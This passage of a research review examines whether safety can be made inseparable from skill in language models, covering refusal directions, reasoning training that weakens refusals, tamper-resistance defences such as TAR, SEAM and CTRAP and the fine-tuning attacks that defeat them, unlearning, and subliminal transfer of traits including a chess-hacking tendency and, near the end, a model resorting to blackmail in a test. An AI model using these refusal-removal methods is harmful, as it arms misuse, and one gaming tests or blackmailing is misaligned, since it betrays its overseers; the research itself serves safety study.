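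They then trained the chat versions further, on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions. The directions mattered for both kinds of training, whereas directions that served only safety should have mattered only for the harmful answers. With the top quarter of directions, Llama 3.2 1B's school mathematics score rose from 13% to 21%, compared with 16% or 17% for the same number of random directions. Its harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.80 to 3.29, compared with at most 3.11 for random directions. When the training data mixed mathematics with harmful answers, removing the directions reduced the harm and the gains in mathematics together.

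The results for activations were similar. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with activations from mathematics problems. But this measure averages the overlap over many directions, so a single direction could control refusal and barely affect the result. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist. They dispute the stronger claim that safety occupies a stable region that a developer can edit without affecting anything else.

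*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that pick out the weights or neurons most important for safety. The study applied each method to ten different sets of harmful prompts and divided the number of components found every time by the number found at least once. A stable safety region would score 1. Most scores fell between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was 0.01.

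The low scores don't rule out a sizeable core of weights common to all the regions, because the measure penalises differences heavily. Suppose each of the ten regions held 100 weights, with 80 common to all ten and 20 found in no other region. The score would be $80/(80 + 10 \times 20) \approx 0.29$, near the bottom of the usual range, even though any two regions would share 80% of their weights.

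Much of any safety core probably serves ordinary tasks too. When Li and colleagues removed the components that also mattered for harmless instructions, one method's score on Llama-2 7B fell from 0.62 to 0.16. This drop is stronger evidence that safety and skill are linked than the low scores are.

### When reasoning practice weakens refusals

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found that harmless training in reasoning can make models comply with more harmful requests, an effect they call reasoning-induced misalignment. After eight open models trained on school mathematics problems with worked solutions, their rate of harmful replies rose by about 5 percentage points on average. Training on the same problems with a copying task in place of the reasoning left the rate almost unchanged.

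The style of the reasoning mattered even more. Yan and colleagues rewrote reasoning traces to take shortcuts, such as seeking quick confirmation of a first guess or following only part of the instructions. Training on these traces made all eight models more harmful, by about 15 points on average. Training on traces with the shortcuts removed made five of the eight safer than they were before training, but Mixtral 8x7B still became 29 points more harmful.

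Yan and colleagues think models lose safety during mathematics training because reasoning and safety compete for the same neurons. In their experiments, the neurons most important for safety changed more during this training than a comparison group did. Their measure of entanglement, which rises when a group of neurons shows safety falling as mathematics improves, correlated with how much safety the models lost. Some of that correlation may be built in, because falling safety is part of the measure's definition. Switching off the shared neurons is a better test. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Yan and colleagues did this, models became both more harmful and worse at reasoning.

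Zhu and colleagues then measured the angle between reasoning and safety in two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their safety direction ran from compliance to refusal, using both kinds of reply to the same 520 harmful prompts. Their reasoning direction ran from incorrect to correct solutions of difficult problems. They compared the two using a cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Because activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, they used a "whitened" cosine that corrects for this:

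$$\cos_w(\hat{R}, \hat{S}) = \frac{\hat{R}^\top \Sigma^{-1} \hat{S}}{\sqrt{(\hat{R}^\top \Sigma^{-1} \hat{R})(\hat{S}^\top \Sigma^{-1} \hat{S})}}$$

Here $\hat{R}$ and $\hat{S}$ are the reasoning and safety directions, and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations normally vary.

The mean absolute cosine was about 0.13, and the sign was negative throughout the middle and later layers. A cosine of −0.13 corresponds to an angle of about 97 degrees, so the reasoning and refusal directions are almost independent but slightly opposed. In whitened coordinates, moving an activation 10 units towards better reasoning would also move it 1.3 units away from refusal. With a cosine of +0.13, the same move would have made the model slightly safer, so a link between safety and skill helps safety only if the cosine is positive. The opposition was much stronger near the end of the 7-billion-parameter model,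 where the cosine reached −0.75.

To measure the effect on behaviour, Zhu and colleagues trained both models on 10,000 harmless reasoning traces from a public distillation dataset. The smaller model's rate of harmful replies rose from 10.0% to 20.3%, and the larger one's from 13.3% to 25.3%. Harm tended to increase more on prompts whose activations had shifted more.

The angle only partly explains the loss of safety. Reasoning scores barely improved, so the loss can't simply be a side effect of better reasoning. In the smaller model, activations moved towards refusal in some layers and away from it in others, with almost no net change. The loss also didn't appear in Qwen2.5 14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B. Gemma's rate of harmful replies fell from 12.7% to 5.0%, though its mathematics got worse. The analysis of the angle covers only the two models that became less safe, so it can't show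 whether the others lacked the same opposition.

Whoever runs the training can counteract the drift. Zhu and colleagues' safety-direction penalty adds a term to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \gamma \, \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^2, \qquad d_\ell = (\mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{new}} - \mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{old}}) \cdot \hat{S}_\ell$$

In each chosen layer $\ell$, $d_\ell$ is how far training has moved the activation $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ along the safety direction. The penalty discourages this movement but does not restrict movement perpendicular to the safety direction.

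With the penalty, harmful replies fell to 10.0% and 11.3%. Scores on graduate-level science questions were 2 to 4 points lower than the original models' scores, and results in competition mathematics were mixed. In the smaller model, a penalty on seven layers failed because the drift continued in later layers, so Zhu and colleagues extended it to fourteen. An imitator who wants to keep the refusals a student already has could use this method.

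### Why refusals cost more to remove from reasoning models

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, repeated the removal experiment on four open reasoning models, three of them trained by distillation. The removal still worked, cutting the share of test prompts that GPT-OSS-20B refused from 93.4% to 3.5%. But scores in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult logic typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value.

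This is the clearest sign that refusal and skill overlap, although the comparison with chat models isn't exact. The tests were harder than those Arditi and colleagues had used, and may have revealed damage that easier tests would miss. Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed the direction used for these scores by averaging over whole reasoning traces, so it may have captured general differences between traces that end in refusal and traces that end in compliance. Removing it could then disturb the model's reasoning even if the decision to refuse were separate from that reasoning.

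A real difference between chat and reasoning models is also plausible, because a chat model has to choose between refusing and answering before its first word, while a reasoning model can choose in its trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that holding the trace fixed removed much of the variation in whether a model refused. If a model reasons its way to a refusal, the refusal will depend on some of the same processes as its other reasoning.

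### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The two bodies of evidence are consistent if recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. A model has to understand some chemistry to recognise that a request for a chemical procedure is dangerous, so a search for everything that contributes to safety will find parts of the network that are also used for ordinary tasks. Turning that recognition into a refusal may need only a few directions, and removing them leaves the model's knowledge of chemistry intact.

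*Minionese* describes direct evidence for this separation. Zhao and colleagues found two different directions in the model's activations, one for harmfulness at the instruction and one for refusal at the tokens just after the instruction. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern after reasoning training. A linear probe like the one Zhang and colleagues used could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. A second probe, trained to predict whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. But both probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, so the refusal decision may have moved into the reasoning trace rather than disappeared.

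Refusals unrelated to harm also seem to use this narrow step. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared safety refusals with refusals to answer questions about things that don't exist, using 213 sets of closely matched prompts to control for topic. In the layer where the two refusal directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models. Features specific to each kind of refusal became prominent mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then represents the reason. If so, a developer could considerably strengthen a model's recognition of harm without making its commitment to refuse any harder to remove.

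### What could a linked teacher pass on through text?

A student model trained only on a teacher's text can pick up the teacher's link between safety and skill only if that link changes what the teacher writes. Reasoning traces may carry some of it. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied two students of DeepSeek's R1 model, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. For some harmful requests, the first sentence of the trace almost completely determined whether the student would refuse. The students nearly always refused when the trace opened with the observation that someone was asking for help with a crime, but complied when it opened by treating the crime as a problem to work out. The same openings had similar effects in both students, which may have learned the pattern from R1, though nobody tested R1 itself.

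The way safety and skill are linked inside the student also matters, and it can work against the teacher's developer. A careless imitator may start with a chat model that already refuses and train it on harmless reasoning. If that student resembles the two smaller Qwen models, it will become less safe, however well safety and skill are linked in the teacher. A willing imitator is in a better position, because a capable student probably recognises harm already, as the DeepSeek student did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The imitator then mainly has to teach it to act on that recognition.

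An unwilling imitator can leave that step out or undo it afterwards, since they hold the student's weights. In the reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, undoing it usually reduced ability noticeably. That loss might deter some people, but it would make safety inseparable only if it were nearly as great a drawback as having to acquire the skill some other way.

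## Can a model be trained to lose its skill when its safety is removed?

Developers can train a model so that tampering with its safety damages its skills, but someone who fine-tunes it for longer, or with slightly different settings, can usually still get a model that is both harmful and capable. Nearly all of this work concerns people who have a model's weights and want to remove its safeguards, not people who see only its text and train another model to imitate it. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the original model is more relevant to imitation, because its text can't pass on knowledge that the model lacks.

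### Practising the attack during training

Ordinary safety training is based only on how the model behaves as released. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposes TAR (tampering attack resistance), which trains the model based on how it would behave after someone tampered with it. TAR has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, for example for 64 steps on text about dangerous biology. In the outer loop, the developer measures how much dangerous ability the copy has gained and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The main experiments started from a model that already had an ordinary safeguard and repeated the outer loop 750 times with varying attacks.

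In symbols, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack. The first loss, averaged over many attacks, is low when the attacked copy is still safe. The second is low when the model still does ordinary tasks well, and the two $\lambda$s set how much each counts. Without the second loss, a developer could satisfy the objective by overwriting the whole model with noise.

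Training works by computing a gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect a loss. Computing the exact gradient for the first term would require tracing how every original weight influenced all 64 steps of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues used an approximation that takes less computation. They treated the attack's total change to the weights as a fixed amount, computed the gradient for the attacked copy and applied it to the original.

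The choice of loss made a large difference. When the goal was only to raise the attacker's training loss, the model learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. Training the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens worked better, and eventually held the attacker back for the whole simulated attack.

They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 25%. The figures after tampering are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

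| Subject | WMDP, undefended | WMDP, TAR before tampering | WMDP, TAR after tampering | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

After the same attacks, the best rival method scored 61.3% on biosecurity, so TAR looked like a breakthrough. But TAR also lowered the model's general-knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points, even though that test left out subjects close to the dangerous one.

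TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored 6.3 for conversation, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

### From blocking one task to wrecking the model

The idea of a model that fails when someone misuses it is older than TAR. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted a pretrained model to give people with a harmful task no advantage over starting from random weights. With $n$ training examples $D_n$, they defined the advantage as

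$$\mathcal{E}^n(\theta) = \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta_{\text{random}}, D_n)\big),$$

where $M$ measures performance and $f$ ranges over the fine-tuning methods the attacker can afford to try. A self-destructing model has an advantage of zero or less on the harmful task. This is close to the benchmark for inseparability, under which removing the safety should cost as much as getting the skill some other way.

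Henderson and colleagues tested this by training a very small language model on professional biographies with gender-neutral pronouns, so that it could identify people's professions but not their gender. They simulated attacks in an inner loop during training. Afterwards, the model could still identify professions, but even in the best of 50 fine-tuning attempts it learned to identify gender only about as well as a model with random weights. An older method, which only removed information about gender from the model's representations, made no difference once the model was fine-tuned. Simulating 16 steps of attack was enough to resist up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, though only for this narrow task.

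Despite the name, these models didn't destroy themselves, since only the blocked task suffered. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) tried to make harmful fine-tuning ruin everything else the model could do. Their method, SEAM, works on two gradients, $g_h$ for the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ for the loss on ordinary tasks. A fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ on harmful answers moves the weights by $-\eta g_h$. For a small step, the two losses change by approximately

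$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_h \approx -\eta \|g_h\|^2, \qquad \Delta \mathcal{L}_b \approx -\eta \, \|g_h\| \, \|g_b\| \cos(g_h, g_b).$$

SEAM adds the cosine between the two gradients to the training loss, which pushes them toward opposite directions. Suppose the harmful loss's gradient has length 2, the ordinary loss's gradient has length 3, their cosine is −0.5 and the step size is 0.1. The attacker's step then reduces the harmful loss by 0.4 but raises the ordinary loss by 0.3. SEAM also makes the model worse at harmful answers before any attack, so an attacker needs more steps, which do more damage. A third term trains refusals, which helps keep the model's ordinary abilities stable.

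SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the protected model scored 17.3% and the original 18.8%. The gradient term roughly tripled the time needed to apply the method. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on 1,000 harmful examples with large steps, its general score fell below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. The score hardly fell without the gradient term, so that term caused the collapse.

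SEAM also worked on kinds of harm absent from its training. With the largest steps, the protected model's harmfulness fell to zero and its general score fell to 26.6%, while the unprotected model had 77.5% harmfulness and a general score of 48.9%. The gentlest attack was more successful, producing 11.7% harmfulness with a general score of 49.7%. That result narrowly meets the definition of a compromised model that Wang and colleagues use elsewhere, which is more than 10% on harmfulness and more than 30% on general ability.

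Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, aimed for a more literal collapse. They define a loss $\ell_{\text{collapse}}$ that is low when the model predicts the word "error" whatever came before, and they train the model on

$$\min_{\theta} \; \ell(\theta; D_{\text{alignment}}) + \lambda \, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; D_{\text{harmful}})\big).$$

The bracket contains the weights as they would be after one harmful step of size $\alpha$. Training therefore looks for weights that behave normally but lie close to weights that produce gibberish. Like TAR, CTRAP simulates an attack, but it simulates only one step and trains the attacked model to be useless instead of safe.

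After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, Gemma 2 9B gave harmful replies 65.5% of the time without the trap and 11.3% with it. One protected model answered a hostile question with "There are no", followed by "error" over and over. Fine-tuning on harmless data mostly worked as well with the trap as without it. Average accuracy in school mathematics across three models was 40.7% either way, though Qwen2 7B dropped from 60.5% to 57.5% with the trap. Safety training took 2.8 times as long with the trap.

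### How long the protection lasts

A developer has to commit to a defence before releasing the weights, while an attacker can study them and then choose how to train. A defence that has withstood particular attacks may therefore fail against a slightly different attack.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They reran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, using the original code and changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. For each attack, the best of the five runs scored over 60% on the biosecurity questions. The published results for two of these attacks had shown no recovery. Attacks were more reliable with a standard training library or a different step-size schedule.

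Much of TAR's protection seems to have come from unstable training. In the failed attacks, the first few gradients were so large that they disrupted training, which common stabilising techniques can prevent. The model also still had the dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning it on harmless biology text, which should have taught it nothing dangerous, largely restored its score. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% in the standard test, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format. The next version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

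In a later, larger test, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, five of which had added defences, including TAR. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they searched over 40 training configurations and recorded the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its general knowledge score. Every model's worst result scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

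In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if the attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defences, including CTRAP, to four models and fine-tuned each for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. In all 72 runs the model became more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a similar scale. On Llama 3.1 8B, at the highest learning rate (the size of each training step), the defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one.

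CTRAP's collapse was much milder in these tests than in its original ones. On one model, Zephyr 7B, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while average accuracy on general tests fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%. An attacker would notice the loss but still have a usable model. Zloczower and colleagues argue that each of the 15 defences they surveyed relies on a limited picture of the attacker, such as a bounded change to the model or a short simulated attack. SEAM has this limitation too, because its equations describe the gradients near the released weights, and the gradients change as the weights move.

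VAA, a defence that trains refusals to survive small changes to the weights, had the best result in these experiments. On Zephyr it kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but the protected model started with a general score of 42.5%, compared with 66.4% for the original. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, and for only three passes through the data, so a longer attack might still succeed.

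They didn't test SEAM, and its collapse under prolonged fine-tuning is still less well tested by outsiders. However, an attacker may be able to get harmful replies without triggering that collapse. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, bypassed both SEAM and TAR without any fine-tuning, raising the share of harmful replies from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and test.

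Current methods can therefore make tampering slower or more awkward, but they don't reliably make safety and skill inseparable, even in the weights. Better training may not be enough. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) derives fundamental limits on defences that try to slow harmful fine-tuning, and suggests that cryptography or changes to the model's architecture are more promising.

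### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this as a way to build tamper resistance into open models. Its 6.9-billion-parameter models include one trained on heavily filtered data and one trained without the filter. If the filtered model lacks the knowledge, an attacker has to teach it, which should take longer than removing a refusal.

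Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that slower relearning does not show that the knowledge is missing. Two models can compute the same function but learn at different speeds because their weights differ. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, $a \times b$. The pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both give an output of 1. But a small training step changes the output in proportion to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the second model learns about fifty times as fast at first.

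Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models in a similar way, without extra training or data, and then fine-tuned the models on biosecurity questions for 293 steps. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, on the training questions and on new ones.

| Model | Training questions (%) | New questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
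| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

The rewriting removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions and more than half of it on new questions. With only three runs, the remaining 6 points could easily be due to chance. A developer could make the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one without removing any knowledge. This is strong evidence against treating slow relearning as proof of safety, at least for short attacks like this one. But Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the answers, so their result doesn't show that the filtered model already contained this knowledge.

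Filtering requires a developer to pretrain the model again, whereas unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Unlearning usually fails in the way TAR did. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested an ideal version of unlearning. They took a model with unwanted knowledge and trained it to imitate another model that had been trained without that knowledge. Its outputs became similar to the second model's, but a few steps of fine-tuning restored the unwanted ability.

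Lee and colleagues then trained a student with random starting weights to imitate an unlearned teacher. The student learned the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones. Unlike the teacher, it had no old knowledge for fine-tuning to recover. Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so they also developed a compromise called UNDO. It adds noise to the weights of a copy of the unlearned model, then trains the copy on the unlearned model's outputs. The noise only partly damages the copy, so it doesn't have to relearn everything. They found that UNDO also made unlearning more robust on the WMDP questions.

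### What reaches a student through text

SEAM's trap depends on how two gradients relate at the model's particular weights, and CTRAP's depends on how the model behaves after one harmful training step from those weights. Training a student on the teacher's text does nothing to give the student's weights either property, so even a perfect collapse mechanism would protect only copies of the teacher itself.

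Missing knowledge, by contrast, limits what the teacher can write. If the teacher doesn't know how to carry out a dangerous procedure, no collection of its replies will explain it. Lee and colleagues' results with a fresh student suggest that this holds even when unlearning has only hidden the knowledge in the teacher's weights. Unlearning that is too weak to protect a model whose weights are published might still protect one that outsiders can only query, as long as they can't get it to reveal the hidden knowledge.

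How much this helps depends on where the student starts. A willing imitator can train a small model from random weights on the outputs of a teacher whose dangerous knowledge has been unlearned, and the result is harder to misuse than the teacher. A careless imitator who also started from random weights would get the same benefit by accident, but is more likely to start from a model already pretrained on dangerous material. Lee and colleagues' first experiment shows that imitating a teacher without such knowledge doesn't reliably erase it from the student. The student might also become better at using it, if Anthropic is right that training on harmless exchanges can strengthen dangerous skills.

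An unwilling imitator can look for the missing knowledge elsewhere. The teacher's outputs give it no shortcut to that knowledge, so they meet the definition of inseparability for that skill, but only trivially. The developer's own customers also lose the skill. That may be acceptable for a few narrow areas of biology, but much less so for hacking, because the knowledge Zhipu wanted from Claude is also what programmers need to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

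## Which traits pass to a student without being shown in the data?

A student can pick up its teacher's preferences, habits and even some skills from text that never shows them. If the two models started from the same weights, lists of numbers can be enough. When the starting weights differ, transfer seems to need ordinary prose or reasoning, and some students pick up nothing. Most of the experiments resemble careless imitation, though some filter out bad-looking examples. Nearly all test traits that are neutral or harmful, so they are only indirect evidence about caution.

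### Owls in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls much more often than before. They called this subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

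The number lists look ordinary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the experiment, in which a typical prompt contains 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and a request for up to ten more values, and the reply begins 654, 823, 571. After one kind of fine-tuning on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, the student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time.

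Training on numbers might change a model's preferences regardless of where the numbers came from, so Cloud and colleagues also trained a baseline student on lists from the original model without the owl instruction. The effect appeared with other animals, with trees, and with computer code or mathematical reasoning in place of numbers. It also appeared with a teacher that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues kept only the teacher's reasoning traces that were correct and looked harmless, yet a student trained on them gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

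In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested that some clue might have slipped through the filters. Alex Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers couldn't identify the trait behind them better than chance. Changing the student is a better test. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano shifted a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a meaningful hint about owls, a different capable model should have learned from it too. The one pair of different models that did influence each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were probably developed from the same earlier version.

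### Why one small step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that the effect follows from how training works. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start, and let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let $h$ be the model's output on the unrelated task, and let $J$ describe how $h$ responds to small changes in the weights near $\theta_0$. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

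$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \approx \eta\, \|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so to this approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the task. If the teacher acquired its trait in a single gradient step, the student's step also reduces the loss that the teacher was trained on, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student is trained to match.

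Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero. The number it writes is $a$, and its liking for owls is $a + b$. Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights to 0.1, so the teacher now writes 0.1. A student that imitates this number with a step size of 0.5 moves $a$ to 0.05 and leaves $b$ at zero. Its liking for owls rises to 0.05, although it was trained only on numbers. If a different model's liking for owls were $b - a$, the same training would lower it to −0.05, which is why the theorem needs a shared starting point.

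The theorem covers only one training step, while real distillation takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result with no guarantee for later steps, particularly once the teacher has moved far from its starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested many steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned digits without training on the spare outputs, and the student then learned to copy only those three outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

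The student learned to recognise digits from a few hundred updates that were only slightly aligned with the direction that would have improved digit recognition. Their average cosine with that direction was 0.0075, which is almost a right angle, but the cosine was positive in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of the updates, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still copied the spare outputs just as well.

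Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, found a similar build-up in language models. They scored each list by how much the teacher's biasing instruction raised its likelihood. A list's score correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with its immediate effect on the student. When they sorted lists into groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between score and accumulated effect was 0.77 to 0.85.

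The theorem assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full outputs, as in probability distillation. In text distillation, the student is trained only on sampled words. The average update to the student is the same, but each sample is noisy, so the student should need far more data.

### What the numbers carry

Two teachers, one told to love owls and the other cats, will often continue a list with the same number, but at some positions they would choose different ones. Schrodi and colleagues called these differing choices divergence tokens and traced the transfer of the preference to them, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Under an earlier theory, certain numbers are tied to certain animals, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of, say, "087". Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer persisted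 when they left such numbers out.

Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data. Blank and colleagues proposed that the student learns a steering vector from it, which is a fixed shift in the model's activations. They computed the shift by subtracting average activations, much as Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction. When they removed this shift from an instructed teacher while it wrote its numbers, students picked up almost none of the preference. When they added it to a teacher without the instruction, students picked up the preference. The student's own activations moved in nearly the same direction, and undoing that movement removed more than half of the acquired preference. For four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the shift had no effect on the original model, and the preference didn't transfer, as the account predicts.

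The evidence for this account is mixed. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that when the teacher's bias came from a steering vector, students reproduced that vector, but they did not when the bias came from a written instruction. The two groups used different models, built their vectors from different prompts and measured activations at different places in the text, which could explain part of the disagreement.

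Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the link between animals and numbers is meaningful by adding random noise to the teacher and student's shared weights. Noise should weaken a link learned from real text, but transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. The link therefore seems to depend partly on accidental connections in a particular set of weights. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, found that the numbers that push a model towards an animal vary between models, even when only the random seed used in training differs.

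Subliminal transfer extends beyond tastes. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a skill, a conditional behaviour and a tendency to cheat would transfer, always with teacher and student built on the same model.

| Trait | What the student trained on | Before (%) | Teacher (%) | Student after (%) | Inheritance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to everyday instructions | 27.3 | 95.2 | 59.8 | 0.48 |
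| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Numbers, with probabilities | about 0 | 95.5 | 23.5 | about 0.25 |
| Hacking the game when losing at chess | Numbers, with probabilities | 10.9 | about 100 | 58.3 | about 0.53 |

The French result is the most relevant to refusals, because refusals are also conditional. The students never answered in French when the name was a man's or there was no name, so they had learned the condition as well as the behaviour. But they were trained on the teacher's probabilities, which outsiders rarely get. With sampled numbers alone, Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. The starting model also mattered. Nemotron 3 Nano, trained on the letter-counting teacher's answers, counted 9.5% of letters correctly, compared with 9.3% for a control.

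Even when a student shares the teacher's starting weights, whether a trait transfers also depends on how the student trains. With the 25,800 cat lists, Feng and colleagues' student named cats only 3% of the time when they adjusted all of its weights. The 87% figure came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, in this case the smallest possible one. With 500,000 lists, adjusting all the weights also produced strong transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that loving cats is a simple change that happens to fit all the lists, and that a student learns it when it has little room to memorise the lists or too many lists to memorise. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that instructing the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and that more complex biases, such as a belief that AI is superior to humans, didn't transfer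 at all.

### Swapping the teacher

An outsider's student usually starts from different weights from the teacher's, so for imitators the more relevant question is whether traits can pass between unrelated models. Feng and colleagues describe early signs that they could, in an effect called phantom transfer. A teacher told to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, answers everyday questions, and filters remove every answer that refers to the favoured subject. Students built on other models can still pick up the preference. However, people and AI judges could often identify the preference by reading the remaining answers.

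In 2026 Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team studied this with traits that had arisen on their own. After normal fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Flash sometimes doubted that the year was 2026. It expressed distress when repeatedly told it was wrong. It also resorted to blackmail in a contrived test where a model handling a company's email finds compromising information about an executive. The team wanted to know why filtering such behaviour out of the fine-tuning data had worked surprisingly badly.

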